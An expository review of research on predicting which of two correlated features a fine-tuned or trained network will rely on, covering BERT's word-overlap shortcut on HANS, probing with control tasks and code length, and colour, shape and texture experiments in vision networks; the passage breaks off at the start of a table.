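# Predicting which feature a fine-tuned model will use from how easily the feature can be extracted

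## Which of two correlated features will a fine-tuned model use?

A machine-learning model learns from labelled examples, and often more than one feature of the examples predicts the label. A feature is anything about an input that a person could label, such as "contains a negation word" or "the object is red". If every photograph of a cow in a training set shows grass and no other photograph does, then "there is a cow" and "there is grass" predict the label equally well, and the training set doesn't determine which one the model will use. A small body of research tries to predict this before training. The leading idea is that a model will favour whichever feature it can already pick out more easily.

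Most of this work concerns models trained in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network adjusts its weights on a very large body of unlabelled text, for instance by guessing hidden words. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller labelled set for one task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) showed that a pretrained language model needed only one extra output layer to reach the best results of its day on eleven language tasks. Each layer between input and output computes a long list of numbers for each word. These lists are the network's internal representations, and the new output layer uses them.

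### BERT and the shared-words shortcut

One of BERT's tasks was natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 such pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI would learn to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, a shortcut they called the lexical overlap heuristic.

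MNLI does encourage the shortcut about shared words, which gives the right answer in 2,158 pairs and the wrong one in 261, or about 89% right where it applies. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the shortcut than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model could handle those by learning an extra shortcut about negation while keeping the one about shared words.

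To find out what models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built a new test set, HANS, from sentence templates. They chose nouns that make sense as either the subject or the object of the verbs, so plausibility gives no clue to the answer. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the overlap pairs in HANS, where chance is 50%, it scored 95% when the shortcut works and 16% when it fails. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"). Three linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS, so the sentences are not especially hard. Crowd workers scored 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, whereas someone using the shortcut would do better on the half where it works.

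Perhaps BERT cannot tell who did what to whom. The evidence on this comes from probes, which are separate classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The simplest probe is a linear readout, a single layer that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the frozen representation. Belinkov reviews the argument for keeping probes that simple, which is that a complex probe can memorise patterns in its training data and score well on information the representation barely holds.

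In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed BERT for semantic roles, such as whether "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" is the one pushing or the one pushed. Their probe, a small two-layer network on frozen BERT, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 91.3 overall and 93.6 on the core roles. Much of that score comes from the words alone, which often suggest the answer in ordinary text but not in HANS. The same kind of probe reached 75.4 on word vectors that carry no information about the surrounding sentence. The task was also easier because the experimenters marked the verb and its participants, so the probe only had to name the relation. Still, context adds about 16 points, and that gain has to come from something BERT computes about the sentence.

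McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased the information, since MNLI is tiny compared with the text BERT had already seen. One of their experiments makes it even less likely. They fine-tuned BERT again on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, which made the training set about 8% larger, and its score on HANS rose to roughly 100% in every category. The same pretrained network could therefore learn the better rule once its training set included pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

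Some of that improvement came from learning the templates, though. When the researchers left certain templates out of the extra data and tested on those, the results were mixed. BERT had originally got every entailed pair with a passive premise right (for example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors"). When the extra data included non-entailed passives but not these entailed ones, it got every one of the entailed pairs wrong. It had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

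### Four kinds of example

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why BERT's answers follow a weaker feature when probes can recover a better one from the model and the training data support both. They simplified the problem to two features and a yes-or-no label. The target feature, here whether the premise entails the hypothesis, determines the label. The spurious feature, here word overlap, is correlated with the label in training but may not be elsewhere. Each example falls into one of four groups, depending on which of the two features it has.

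The table gives one sentence pair for each group. "Yes" means "entailed". The last four columns show the answer under each of four simple rules that a model might have learned: follow the target feature, follow overlap, answer yes only if both features hold, or answer yes if either holds.

| Kind of example | Premise → hypothesis | Correct answer | Target rule | Overlap rule | Both needed | Either enough |
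|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | The judge was paid by the actor → The actor paid the judge | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither | You outwitted me → You have never outwitted me | no | no | no | no | no |
| Spurious only | The actor was paid by the judge → The actor paid the judge | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Target only | Clearly, yes → Obviously, the answer is yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

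Now suppose a training set contains examples of the "both" and "neither" kinds and nothing else. This is a perfectly ambiguous training set. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, the average penalty for wrong answers over the training examples:

$$L(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output on example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the penalty. The formula depends on the model only through its outputs on the training inputs. All four rules give the same outputs on "both" and "neither" examples, so the sum is the same for each rule. Adding more pairs from the top two rows of the table would still leave the four rules tied.

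Which feature the model uses depends on its inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well. This bias can come from the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure or an added penalty on large weights. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. On the overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, BERT scored 16% and the other three scored 1% or 2%. The researchers could not tell how much of BERT's lead came from its design and how much from its pretraining, which the other three had not had.

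MNLI is not perfectly ambiguous, because it contains those 261 contrary pairs. In these spurious-only examples, the spurious feature holds and the target feature does not, so the target rule has the lower loss. The advantage is small, since a model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. Lovering and colleagues control the evidence against the spurious feature by varying the share of spurious-only examples in the training set, which is zero when the set is perfectly ambiguous.

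### How a test set shows which feature won

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains mostly examples on which the rules agree. A model can score 84% on it by following any of them. Only the bottom two rows of the table separate the rules, and both are needed. On spurious-only examples, a model using the overlap rule answers yes, while a model that requires both features answers no, as does a model following the target. Target-only examples are needed to distinguish the last two. Researchers use "reliance" on a feature to mean how far a model's decisions follow that feature on inputs where the features disagree.

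HANS has no target-only examples, since every pair in it has full word overlap. It can show that overlap is enough to make BERT answer "entailment", but not whether BERT also needs overlap to do so. Target-only examples are missing because they are harder to produce. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) point out in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* that a few templates can generate any number of overlapping pairs that are not entailments, while entailed pairs without shared words probably need a person to write them.

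Experiments by Jha and colleagues show how accuracy on only one kind of example can mislead. They gave a small network sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence, and the target feature was something harder to spot, such as the first number being equal to the last. After training on 200,000 examples that had both features or neither, the network did well on those two kinds and badly on the other two, as a network following the rule "a 2 means yes, no 2 means no" would. The researchers then mixed in examples with only the target feature. Up to about 2,000 of these, accuracy on target-only examples rose, but accuracy on "neither" examples stayed flat or fell. The network had probably switched from "no 2 means no" to "no 2 means yes" and still relied only on the 2. Only with more target-only examples did accuracy rise on all four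 kinds together, which no rule based on the 2 alone could produce.

How strongly a fine-tuned model prefers the shortcut also varies a great deal between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the added output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI data, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Over all the overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%, so the BERT that scored 16% in the original HANS study was well below average but not an outlier. The preference for the shortcut persisted across runs, since hardly any did better than chance on these pairs.

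McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the loss having many low points that training could equally well reach, so that small chance differences decide where a run ends up. Some support for this comes from Juneja and colleagues, who later grouped the same 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that this grouping essentially matched the split between the models that handled the overlap pairs fairly well and those that failed on them.

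### What a successful forecast would look like

A test set on which the two features disagree shows which one the model uses after training, but predicting this beforehand is harder. Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities determine how much a model uses the target feature. One is the number of spurious-only examples it sees, and the other is how easy the target feature is to extract from the pretrained representations compared with the spurious one. This ease is called extractability. It can be measured by probe accuracy, but Lovering and colleagues used a code length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the question to models that learn from rewards instead of labels.

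To predict which feature a model will use, the measurement has to be made before fine-tuning. A probe trained on the finished model may explain the outcome, but it can't forecast it. The probe also needs examples that have one feature without the other, even if the fine-tuning set has none. If every example has both features or neither, a probe for overlap and a probe for entailment learn the same labels. This requirement limits the method's usefulness, because anyone with many examples that separate the features could train on them instead, as the augmented-MNLI experiment did. A forecast is therefore most useful when those examples are scarce or expensive to make.

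The forecaster also needs a list of candidate features, and that list may omit the one the model uses. Someone comparing overlap with entailment would be unlikely to measure "the premise is passive", yet BERT seems to have used that feature once the passive pairs were unbalanced. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes a method that needs no such list. It considers everything a representation offers for a task and does not assume which features are spurious, so it is not meant to predict which of two named features a model will use.

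The prediction has to beat the simple rule of always choosing the surface feature, which the HANS results suggest would often be right. A measurement is useful only if it also identifies the cases where the target feature wins, or predicts how much contrary evidence a model will need before it switches. Even a good measurement of the pretrained weights can't predict how individual runs will differ. All 100 BERT models started from the same weights, so any score taken from those weights is identical for the run that got 0% of the swaps right and the run that got 66%. The score could predict the average, or perhaps the spread.

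## Code length as a measure of how easily a feature is read out

The obvious way to score a feature in a pretrained model is by a probe's accuracy. One could probe BERT for word overlap and for entailment, and call the feature with the higher accuracy the easier one. But a probe can memorise, which is the risk Belinkov describes, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how far this can distort such scores in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

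### Random labels that a probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang worked mainly with part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier gives each word of a text one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The representations came from ELMo, a language model of BERT's generation. Hewitt and Liang also built what they call a control task by assigning a random tag to every word in the vocabulary and relabelling the whole corpus to match, so that "walk" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag.

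A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe could memorise nearly all the random tags, its 97.3% on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. It may have just learned the usual tag for each word, such as verb for "walk", an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

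Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity (26.0 points for the linear probe, 4.5 for the larger one) and recommend choosing probes with high selectivity. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on this task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not raise it.

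Selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the representation's, though, because accuracy on random tags depends on both. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the representations came from a model with random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same linear probe memorised random tags less well from ELMo's second layer (about 65%) than from its first (71%). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that giving each word a fixed random tag removes the ambiguity of real language and may leave a rather trivial task.

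Comparing two features is also difficult in practice because the result may depend on the probe's size and amount of training data, which the researcher has to choose. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that penalizes the probe for both its size and the amount of training data it uses.

### Alice sends the labels to Bob

In an imaginary transmission, Alice and Bob both have the representations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of $n$ inputs. Alice also has a label $y_i$ for each input, such as "overlap" or "no overlap", and wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible.

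Suppose for now that they already share a probe, which assigns a probability $p(y\mid x)$ to each possible label. They can then agree on a code that gives probable labels short codewords and improbable labels long ones, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. The best such code has a total length of

$$L_p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

give or take one bit on the whole message. A label to which the probe gave probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one at 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one at 0.01 costs 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. Nobody has to build the code, because the length is all that matters.

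The formula is also the cross-entropy loss, the usual training penalty for classifiers, summed over the examples and expressed in bits. Training a probe to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to shorten the message. The natural baseline is the uniform code, which ignores the representations and uses $\log_2 K$ bits for each label when there are $K$ possible labels. Encoding the labels of the 950,028 training words in the part-of-speech data this way would take about 5.2 million bits.

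Alice also has to get her trained probe to Bob somehow, because he can't train it himself without the labels. The code length includes the bits this takes. If those bits weren't counted, code length would have the same weakness as accuracy, because Alice could use a probe that had memorised every random tag to send the tags in almost no bits.

Sending the weights directly takes too many bits to be useful. Voita and Titov's default probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units on top of 1,024 inputs, or about 2.07 million weights. At the standard 32 bits each, the weights take 66 million bits, almost thirteen times as many as sending the labels with no probe. Voita and Titov use two methods that need fewer bits.

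### The variational code

The variational code still sends the weights, but only as precisely as the task requires. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over weight settings. Training then produces a second distribution $\beta$ over the weights in place of one exact setting, and the total cost is

$$L^{\text{var}}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)$$

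The first term is the code length of the labels from the earlier formula, averaged over weights $\theta$ drawn from $\beta$. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights, given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log_2\beta(\theta)-\log_2\alpha(\theta)$ over the same draws. It is zero when $\beta$ equals the prior $\alpha$ and grows as training narrows $\beta$ or moves it further from the prior. A weight whose exact value hardly matters can keep a broad distribution and so adds few bits. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, and a more complex probe lowers that sum only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights.

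### The online code

With the online code, Alice does not send the probe's weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random starting weights and training procedure, and cut the data into blocks ending at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$. The transmission then runs as follows.

1. Alice sends the labels of the first block with the uniform code.
2. Both train the same probe on that block. Since they share the procedure and the random seed, they end up with identical weights.
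3. Alice uses this probe to encode the labels of the second block, which it has not seen, and Bob decodes them.
4. Both train a new probe on the first two blocks, Alice uses it for the third, and so on to the end.

The total is

$$L^{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{i=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

where $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the examples up to position $t_{j-1}$. Voita and Titov put 0.1% of the data in the first block. Each of the ten later blocks roughly doubles what Bob has, until the last one takes him from half the data to all of it, so the measurement takes ten rounds of training. An exact version would retrain the probe after every single label, which, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes, is the reason for using blocks.

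The online code length includes the description of the probe implicitly, through the extra bits needed to encode labels in the early blocks, when the probe is poorly trained. To isolate these extra bits, one can subtract the code length of all the labels under the final probe, trained on everything, from the online total. The difference arises because Bob doesn't know the weights at the start. Until recently, treating it as a measure of the probe's description length was more an interpretation than a theorem. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected difference is at least as large as a description length of the trained weights, provided the model fits its training labels closely without simply memorising them. That condition can't be checked directly for real networks, so they tested a consequence on 540 image classifiers and found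 a correlation of 0.92 between this difference and the gap between test loss and training loss. These were whole networks, not probes on frozen representations, so the support for the probing case is indirect.

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of examples it has trained on. If the probe is retrained after every label, the expected length of the online code is the area under this learning curve from zero to $n$. Coding in blocks replaces the curve with a staircase, which normally lies a little above it because the probe stays fixed until the next block ends. Test accuracy reflects only the end of the curve, after the probe has trained on all the examples.

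The online and variational codes are both older than probing. Whitney and colleagues credit Jorma Rissanen (1978) with the underlying principle that the best model gives the shortest total description of the data, and Voita and Titov credit him with the online code (1984). In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) trace the online code to Dawid's "prequential" statistics, also from 1984, which is why many papers call it the prequential code. They trace the variational code for neural networks to Hinton and Van Camp (1993). If the receiver predicted each label by averaging over all weight settings, weighted by how plausible the earlier labels make them, the online code length would be minus the logarithm of the Bayesian evidence. The evidence is the probability a model class gives to the labels, averaged over its weights as they are distributed before seeing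 any data. This result follows from the chain rule in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020).

Blier and Ollivier applied both codes to whole image classifiers and found that the variational code compressed surprisingly poorly. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the uniform code needed 166 kilobits, the best variational code 89.0, and the best online code 45.3. On handwritten digits, the variational code was more than five times as long as the online code. Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed much more closely on probes, and speculate that the earlier gap came from the particular variational method used. They consider the online code easier to implement because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

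### Two features that end at the same loss

An invented example shows how code length differs from accuracy. Each of 1,000 inputs has a yes-or-no label for feature A and another for feature B, and the blocks end at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 inputs. For either feature, each label in the first block takes one bit to encode. After that, the probe for A predicts well almost immediately, while the probe for B needs several hundred examples.

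| Labels sent | Number | A, bits per label | A, total bits | B, bits per label | B, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 125 | 1 | 125 | 1 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 125 | 0.10 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 112.5 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.6 | 150 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.02 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | | 160 | | 397.5 |

By the last block, both probes use 0.02 bits per label, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.986 for the right answer. Their accuracies would probably be indistinguishable, but the code lengths are 160 bits for A and 397.5 for B, so A is much more extractable. If the final probes, trained on all 1,000 examples, also use 0.02 bits per label, the labels take 20 bits in each case, and the remaining 140 bits for A and 377.5 for B encode the probe.

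The totals also depend on where the blocks end. Of A's 160 bits, 125 come from the first block, which is encoded before any probe exists, and B's total includes the same 125. Without those shared bits, A would take 35 bits and B 272.5, so B's code would be nearly eight times as long as A's instead of two and a half times. A smaller first block, such as Voita and Titov's 0.1% of the data, adds fewer shared bits. Comparisons and ratios of code lengths should use the same blocks and the same amount of data for both features.

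A probe can also do worse than guessing. Blier and Ollivier saw this with a large network on CIFAR-10, which overfitted the first few blocks of images and made confident errors on the next ones. Its code length per label fell below that of the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but because of the early errors, its total code length stayed above the uniform code's until 5,000 images.

### Real and random tags in ELMo

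Voita and Titov tested the measure on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks, predicting real parts of speech and predicting random tags. ELMo was trained on language, so they expected its representations to be better organised for the real tags. They used the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Layer 0 of ELMo gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while layers 1 and 2 take the surrounding words into account. The table gives accuracy on the test set and code length in kilobits, with real tags first and random tags second.

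| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random | Online code, real / random | Variational code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, probably because a word like "walk" has the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb. No probe on that layer can always get the word's real tag right, whereas its random tag never changes. The online code for the random tags is still about 75% longer. A probe trained on the first 950 words can only guess the random tag of a word that wasn't among them, so it has to learn each word's tag separately. Similar words tend to have the same real tag, so the probe predicts real tags well much earlier.

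The difference also appears in the size of the variational probes, because their training removes units that don't reduce the total code length. The layer 0 probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had reduced probe size and training data by hand, and Voita and Titov point out that these were indirect ways of penalizing what the two codes penalize automatically.

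They then repeated the experiment with ten probes, with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units in each. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, and higher for the real tags only with the two 50-unit probes. Both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten settings. Accuracy therefore gives the wrong answer about which labels the representation is organised around, although the random tags are easy to decode from layer 0 once a probe has seen enough data.

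The online code for real tags was shorter than the code for random tags with every probe, but the size of the gap varied. The code for real tags stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits, while the code for random tags ranged from 275 to 438, depending mostly on the probe's width. The ratio of random to real therefore ranged from about 1.7 to 2.7 on identical representations. This variation hardly matters for deciding which code is shorter, but it matters a good deal if the ratio is used to predict something.

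Random tags can still be compressed when each word keeps the same tag, because the tag has to be learned only once, however often the word appears. At layer 0, the online code for random tags is about 17 times shorter than the uniform code, compared with 30 times shorter for real tags. But labels drawn at random for each example can rarely be compressed much. Blier and Ollivier give the standard counting argument that there are fewer short messages than possible label sequences, so for 1,000 fair coin flips, any given code has at most about a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits.

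Another comparison used ELMo with every weight above layer 0 replaced by random ones. Probes are surprisingly accurate on such models, so accuracy tends to understate what training contributed. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively. Voita and Titov also reran the semantic-role task that Tenney and colleagues had used on BERT. The code length was 381 kilobits for layer 0, 365 for layer 1 with random weights, and 212 for layer 1 with trained weights. Nearly all the benefit of context therefore came from training.

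There is no agreed correct choice between layers 1 and 2. Accuracy couldn't settle it, because layer 1 scored higher with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31) and layer 2 scored higher with another (97.48 against 97.38). The code lengths were well separated over five seeds and favoured layer 1, but Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favoured layer 2. Code length's stability makes it easier to work with, but doesn't by itself make it the right measure.

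### From the representation to the model's behaviour

A code length describes how quickly one kind of probe can learn one set of labels from one fixed representation, given a certain amount of data. Whitney and colleagues warn that the ranking can change with the amount of data. Voita and Titov made no claim about what a model would do after further training. They didn't fine-tune ELMo, and they had no test on which two features gave different answers.

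Even the claim that a model currently uses a feature needs separate evidence. The random tags are an extreme case, since probes can decode them with over 90% accuracy from a network whose training gave it no reason to represent them. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) use online code lengths, with random labels as a control, to test whether the representations in Chronos, Amazon's time-series forecasting model, distinguish low-frequency from high-frequency waves. They consider this evidence only correlational, so they also erase the linear trace of the distinction from each layer and measure how far the frequency of the generated waves drifts from that of the input.

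Using code length to predict fine-tuning requires a further assumption, that whatever lets a probe learn a feature from few examples will also make the full model rely on it. This is plausible. Suppose features A and B both predict every training label. A model that learns A within the first hundred examples soon has a loss near zero, and further training then does little to shift its weights toward B. But fine-tuning, unlike probing, changes the representations as well as the output layer, so a feature that was hard to read out at the start may become easier to read out during training. A probe can't detect this because it is trained while the model's weights are frozen.

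## Colour, shape and texture in vision networks trained from scratch

Artificial images let an experimenter choose exactly which features predict the label, then check whether a network learns to use the one that was easiest to read out at the start. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran this check in *What shapes feature representations?* on networks with random starting weights, so pretraining could not explain anything a probe found beforehand.

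Each image in the Trifeature dataset shows one object with one of ten shapes (such as a triangle or a trapezoid), one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The dataset has 100 versions of every combination, 100,000 images in all, with each object turned by up to 45 degrees and placed at random in the frame. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to tell the textures apart, whereas a shape can fill a square 128 pixels wide.

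The networks were AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50. Both are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and pass the results through further layers. To find out what a network represented, Hermann and Lampinen froze it and trained a linear decoder to predict the shape, texture or colour from the activations of an upper layer. The three features varied independently across the images used for decoding. Each feature had seven possible values, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

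### What training adds and removes

All three features were decodable above chance before any training. Colour was the easiest to decode, with perfect accuracy from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, followed by shape and then texture. The order was the same in both networks and in each AlexNet layer tested. Random filters still respond differently to red and blue pixels, which is probably why colour was decoded so accurately.

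Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one feature while the other two varied independently of the label. Training made the target feature more decodable, unless it was already 100% decodable. The other two features became less decodable than in untrained networks but stayed above chance.

In the ambiguous case, two features matched perfectly, so that every triangle was red, every trapezoid orange, and so on, and either feature alone predicted every label. When shape and colour matched, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. In two of the three AlexNet layers, shape was even less decodable than before training. When shape and texture matched, shape was more decodable than texture, which fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, colour was again more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable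 than texture. ResNet-50 also lost some of its initial information about shape when colour was available. Training can therefore reduce a feature's extractability as well as increase it.

### A linear feature against a harder one

Hermann and Lampinen also built a dataset in which one feature was harder to extract by design. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 carried a feature that a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 carried an XOR feature, which is 1 when exactly one of the first two bits in that half is 1. No linear layer can compute XOR from the bits $a$ and $b$, because the weighted sum $w_1a+w_2b+c$ would have to be positive for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and negative for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2c>0$, and adding the other two gives $w_1+w_2+2c<0$, which is a contradiction.

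The XOR feature's predictivity, meaning how often it agreed with the label, was 90%. The linear feature's predictivity ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%, and Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 examples at each level. They measured the network's reliance on one feature by testing it on data in which the other feature carried no information.

When the linear feature had low predictivity, the network relied on XOR. As the linear feature became more predictive, the network shifted towards it, and at 80% predictivity it already relied more on the linear feature, even though XOR was more predictive, at 90%. The experimenters set the errors in the two features independently, so at these levels the features disagree in about 26% of the training examples, or roughly 67 of 256. XOR is right in about 46 of those.

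Decodability in the untrained network would have been a correct hint here too. The linear feature could be decoded with about 75% accuracy, and XOR only at chance. When the linear feature had a predictivity of only 65%, the network still learned it first, and its influence then declined as the network picked up XOR. Even then, the network followed XOR less than 80% of the time.

### Three features, two pairs

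Hermann and Lampinen conclude that analysing an untrained network can be a low-compute way to predict which features it might use. The image evidence for this is thin. They ranked three features but tested the ranking on two pairs, since they did not report a contest between colour and texture. Random guessing would get both pairs right one time in four. Finding the same order in ResNet-50 helps somewhat, but both networks are convolutional, and that design may itself produce the order. The method also predicts only which feature a network will prefer, not how strongly. Colour was already decoded with 100% accuracy, so accuracy couldn't show how much easier it was to extract than shape. Measuring code length might have shown this.

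The image results are also only indirect evidence of reliance, because they measured what a decoder could read from the trained network. They did not test how the network classified a triangle in the colour that had always gone with trapezoids. Their experiment with binary lists suggests that decodability and reliance can differ. The linear feature stayed fairly decodable even when it had no predictivity and the network wasn't relying on it, whereas XOR was decodable only in the networks that used it, and larger nonlinear decoders did little better. High decodability of colour after training is therefore weak evidence that the network uses colour, while the drop in shape decodability is somewhat better evidence that it makes little use of shape. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, draws the same distinction: a late layer can hold information that a decoder reads accurately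 but that has no effect on the prediction.

### Letting the features disagree

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured the choice in the networks' answers. They named their set-up after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly people switch between rules for sorting cards. Suppose there are $K$ features with $L$ values each. In the training images, all the features change together, so each of them determines the label. The test images contain every combination of values, and a network gets a separate score for each feature $k$:

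$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\big]$$

Here $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image with those values and $f$ is the network's prediction. A network that always classifies by colour scores 1 for colour and $1/L$ for shape, because each colour appears equally often with every shape.

Scimeca and colleagues used two datasets. DSprites consists of simple figures on a black background. They added colour to it and compared colour, shape, scale and orientation, with three values each. UTKFace has about 33,000 photographs of faces, which they sorted by age, gender and ethnicity, with two values each. They trained a fully connected network, a small 20-layer ResNet, and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. They ran each experiment ten times with different starting weights.

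On DSprites, all three architectures relied almost completely on colour. The fully connected network and the Vision Transformer scored about 33% on the other features, as a network relying only on colour would. ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On faces, no single feature dominated, but every architecture relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers left out the leading feature and trained again, the remaining features kept their order.

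The DSprites order was stable across runs, whereas reliance on word overlap varied widely among the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned. On faces, none of the three features fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on images like those used in training. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature, which a forecast limited to labelled features would miss.

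### The loss around each solution

The loss on the ambiguous images doesn't distinguish a network that follows colour from one that follows orientation, so Scimeca and colleagues examined how the loss changes as the weights move away from each solution. Ordinary training on the ambiguous set almost never produces a network that follows orientation, so they trained one on all combinations of features, with orientation as the label. They did the same for each of the other features.

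They compared these solutions in three ways:

- They plotted the loss on the ambiguous images around each ResNet-20 solution. It rose gently around the colour solution and steeply around the orientation one, so the colour solution is a "flatter" minimum.
- They shifted the weights by a random amount and trained again, to see how far they could move before the network stopped returning to the same feature. The region from which training returns is called the basin of attraction. Networks that started even far from the colour solution returned to colour, and networks shifted away from the other solutions drifted towards colour as well.
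- They connected pairs of solutions by a curve of weights along which the loss on the ambiguous images stays near zero. On the curve from colour to orientation, networks followed colour nearly all the way and switched close to the end.

All this suggests that the weights which solve the ambiguous task by colour vastly outnumber those that solve it by orientation, so training is much more likely to reach one of them. Scimeca and colleagues explain the imbalance by complexity. Earlier theory gives an upper bound on the probability that randomly drawn weights produce a function $f$, roughly

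$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. Complex functions are therefore rare. Nobody can compute $K$, so they estimated it by the size of the smallest ResNet-20 variant that could fit a feature's labels with less than 1% training error. The table compares the results for DSprites.

| Feature | Order of use by ResNet-20 | Order by size of basin | Parameters needed |
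|---|---|---|---|
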